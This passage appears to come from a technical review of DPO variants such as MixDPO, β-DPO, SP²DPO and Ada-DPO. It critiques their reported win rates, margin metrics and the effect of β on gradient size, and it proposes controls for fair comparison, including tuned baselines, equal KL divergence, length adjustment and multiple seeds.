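The team tested MixDPO on data from three different groups of annotators. PRISM contains conversations rated by more than 1,500 people and records their age, education and other characteristics. Some of the conversations deliberately concern values or controversial subjects. Community Alignment has 3,196 annotators from several cultures, and the team used its English examples. Anthropic HH, the source of HH-RLHF, relied on about 115 crowd workers and does not identify who gave each label.

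GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows win rates.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, LogNormal | MixDPO, Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
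| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The headline gain of 11.2 points is for the Gamma version on PRISM with Pythia-2.8B, but the same version lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. The LogNormal version never did worse than DPO, but its gain was statistically significant only on PRISM with Pythia-2.8B.

The headline gain is smaller in a second set of results in the same paper. In that set, DPO's win rate on PRISM with Pythia-2.8B is 58.7% instead of 51.1%, and the Gamma version's is 64.0%, a gain of 5.3 points. DPO's win rate on Community Alignment with Llama is 60.6% instead of 70.7%. The paper does not explain these differences, which are as large as most of the gains it reports.

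The second set also includes a version that draws β from a fixed LogNormal distribution. This version reached 63.5% on PRISM with Pythia-2.8B, while the version that learned the distribution at the recommended rate reached 61.0%. On this dataset and model, the gain doesn't seem to depend on learning how much annotators vary.

Imai and colleagues did not tune the baseline. They always ran DPO with β = 0.1, but ran MixDPO with two families of distributions and three learning rates for each. The distributions also started with a mean of about 0.12, which training could change, so MixDPO could reach a better average β than DPO's fixed value. Running DPO with β set to the learned mean would show how much the spread of β contributes.

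### Margins as a measure of how groups fare

To test whether MixDPO helps people who are overlooked in the average, the team split the PRISM test comparisons by age, gender, education, employment and type of conversation. For each subgroup, they averaged the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With Pythia-2.8B, both versions of MixDPO matched or exceeded DPO in every subgroup. The average over all comparisons rose, as did the average that weights subgroups equally.

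Imai and colleagues prefer this measure because it uses people's own choices rather than an AI judge's. But it doesn't fairly compare methods with different scales. Halving β in DPO doubles the Δ needed to express the same preference, so margins can grow without the model predicting anyone's choices better. Similarly, a 95% preference requires a Δ of 49 under the starting Gamma distribution, compared with 29 under DPO. If every subgroup's average Δ was already positive, scaling them all up would produce gains in every subgroup, as reported.

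An average margin can rise while predictions get worse. Suppose one model's margins on four comparisons are 20, 1, 1 and 1, and another's are 60, −1, −1 and −1. The second model has the higher average, 14.25 against 5.75, but ranks only one pair correctly instead of four. The share of choices each model predicts correctly in each subgroup would avoid this problem, because it does not depend on the scale of the margins. So would the loss on held-out choices, if each model's scale is first refitted on separate data.

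The scale also complicates the claim that MixDPO makes disagreement measurable. Imai and colleagues interpret the variance of the learned β as a measure of how much annotators disagree, and report that it fell quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed higher on the other two datasets. But multiplying every β by a constant and dividing every Δ by it leaves the loss unchanged. If every β halves, the variance falls to a quarter of its value, although people differ just as much in relative terms. The mean of β was also lower on Anthropic HH, so part of the low variance may only reflect the scale. The standard deviation divided by the mean, which equals 1/√k in the Gamma version, would be a better measure.

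### Beta also changes the size of each step

Any comparison between values of β faces another difficulty. For the DPO loss, the slope with respect to Δ is

−β · σ(−βΔ).

The β inside the logistic function determines how large Δ should become, and the β in front multiplies the gradient. Δ is zero at the start of training, so the slope is −β/2, and halving β halves the first step. Kruzhilov confirmed this on Qwen3-4B, where the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% as β varied by a factor of 20.

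When Kruzhilov trained on HelpSteer3 using plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, lowering β moved the policy further from the reference model, as is usually expected, but only while β stayed above a certain value. The table shows the KL divergence per token from the reference model and the average Δ on validation pairs.

| β | KL divergence per token | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
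| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

A simple model explains the peak. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops once the slope is smaller than some tolerance s. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) = s gives

Δ = (1/β) · log(β/s − 1).

If β is below 2s, the slope is under the tolerance from the start and the policy hardly moves. Δ is largest at β ≈ 4.6s and falls beyond that because a larger β needs a smaller Δ. Kruzhilov estimated s from the same experiment, so the match in peak position proves little, but the curve also has roughly the right shape on both sides of the peak.

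The optimiser determines how much this matters in practice. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a constant factor largely cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation fails only when β is very small, about 0.000001 to 0.00001 at the start of two test runs. For values between 0.01 and 0.2, Adam removes the effect almost completely.

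However, Adam cannot cancel a β that varies between comparisons. Its running estimate covers many batches, so a pair with three times the β still has three times the initial influence. SP²DPO relies on this effect to favour clear preferences, but in β-DPO it works against the stated aim. Wu and colleagues raise β to make updates more cautious, but a larger β strengthens the push on any comparison whose margin βΔ is between zero and about 1.28, and weakens it only above that range.

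Validation loss is also a misleading guide to choosing β. The DPO loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a Δ of 100 at β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a Δ of 50 at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov trained one model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After the first epoch, their validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005. Yet the first model ended about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the second.

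### The centred loss and Ada-DPO

Kruzhilov removes the factor in front by dividing the DPO loss by β, and subtracts a constant so that the loss is zero when Δ is zero:

(1/β) · log[(1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2].

The slope of this centred loss is −σ(−βΔ), which is −1/2 at the start for any β. In the stopping model, the final Δ now always grows as β shrinks. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes −Δ/2, which is linear and keeps decreasing without limit as the margin grows.

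The centred loss separates the effects of β and the learning rate, but it isn't a better objective than DPO, because for a fixed β both have the same best policy. Multiplying the learning rate by β should make the two losses train identically under plain gradient descent. Over eight seeds on HelpSteer3, length-adjusted win rates were 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the centred loss with this adjustment, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

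Ada-DPO had already removed the factor two years earlier, because the τ in front of its loss, −τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρτ, cancels the division inside. Its slope is −σ(−Δ/τ), the same as for the centred loss with β = 1/τ. The losses themselves are also closely related. Since ρ = ρ₀ − log 2,

Ada-DPO loss = centred loss + ρ₀τ.

Ada-DPO therefore amounts to the centred loss with a separate β for each comparison and a penalty of ρ₀ per unit of scale. The centred loss falls as τ rises whenever Δ is nonzero, so without the penalty every scale would go to its upper bound.

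| Method | Source of the scale | Size of the slope when Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The developer | β/2 |
| β-DPO | The average margin of the batch | β/2, with β for the batch |
| SP²DPO | A language model's ratings | β/2, with β for the pair |
| AdaDPO | The probabilities of the two responses | β/2 |
| MixDPO | A learned distribution | half the average β |
| Ada-DPO | The comparison's own margin | 1/2 |

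Removing the factor doesn't alone make a comparison with DPO fair. At β = 0.1, DPO starts with a slope of 0.05 and Ada-DPO with 0.5, so under plain gradient descent the same learning rate gives Ada-DPO steps ten times as large. Adam would remove most of that difference, but each method still needs its own learning-rate search.

### Controls for a fair test

To test any adaptive scale convincingly, researchers would first tune both β and the learning rate for ordinary DPO, with as many trials as the new method gets. *AdaDPO* did this, He and colleagues tuned only β, and Imai and colleagues tuned neither. Researchers should also choose the best settings on prompts that are not used in the final comparison.

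The test would also compare policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model. An adaptive scale changes how far a policy moves from that model, and a fixed β could often move it just as far. Training each method at several strengths and plotting quality against KL divergence would show whether the adaptive policy is better at the same distance or only stopped at a better distance. None of the four new methods had such a test.

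Comparisons also need to control for response length, because AI judges tend to favour longer answers. In the SP²DPO experiments, random values of β gave Qwen3-4B a higher raw win rate than tuned DPO (19.3% against 18.9%), but a lower one after adjustment for length (6.0% against 7.5%). Length-adjusted scores help, but comparing answers of similar length would be a stronger check.

Several training seeds are necessary because the reported gains are small. Kruzhilov found a standard deviation of 2.4 points in the length-adjusted win rate over the eight seeds of ordinary DPO on HelpSteer3. With that much variation, two runs of the same method would differ by two points or more about half the time. The best AlpacaEval 2 gains for β-DPO, AdaDPO and SP²DPO are between one and three points, with no results from repeated training runs.

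Finally, showing that a method handles disagreement requires separate results for different groups of annotators. Only Imai and colleagues provide any, and they used margins. PRISM records who made each choice, so researchers could train tuned DPO, MixDPO, Ada-DPO and group-robust DPO on the same comparisons and measure how accurately each predicts held-out choices in every group. They could also report results separately for people who often disagree with the majority, since age or education may not identify those people well.
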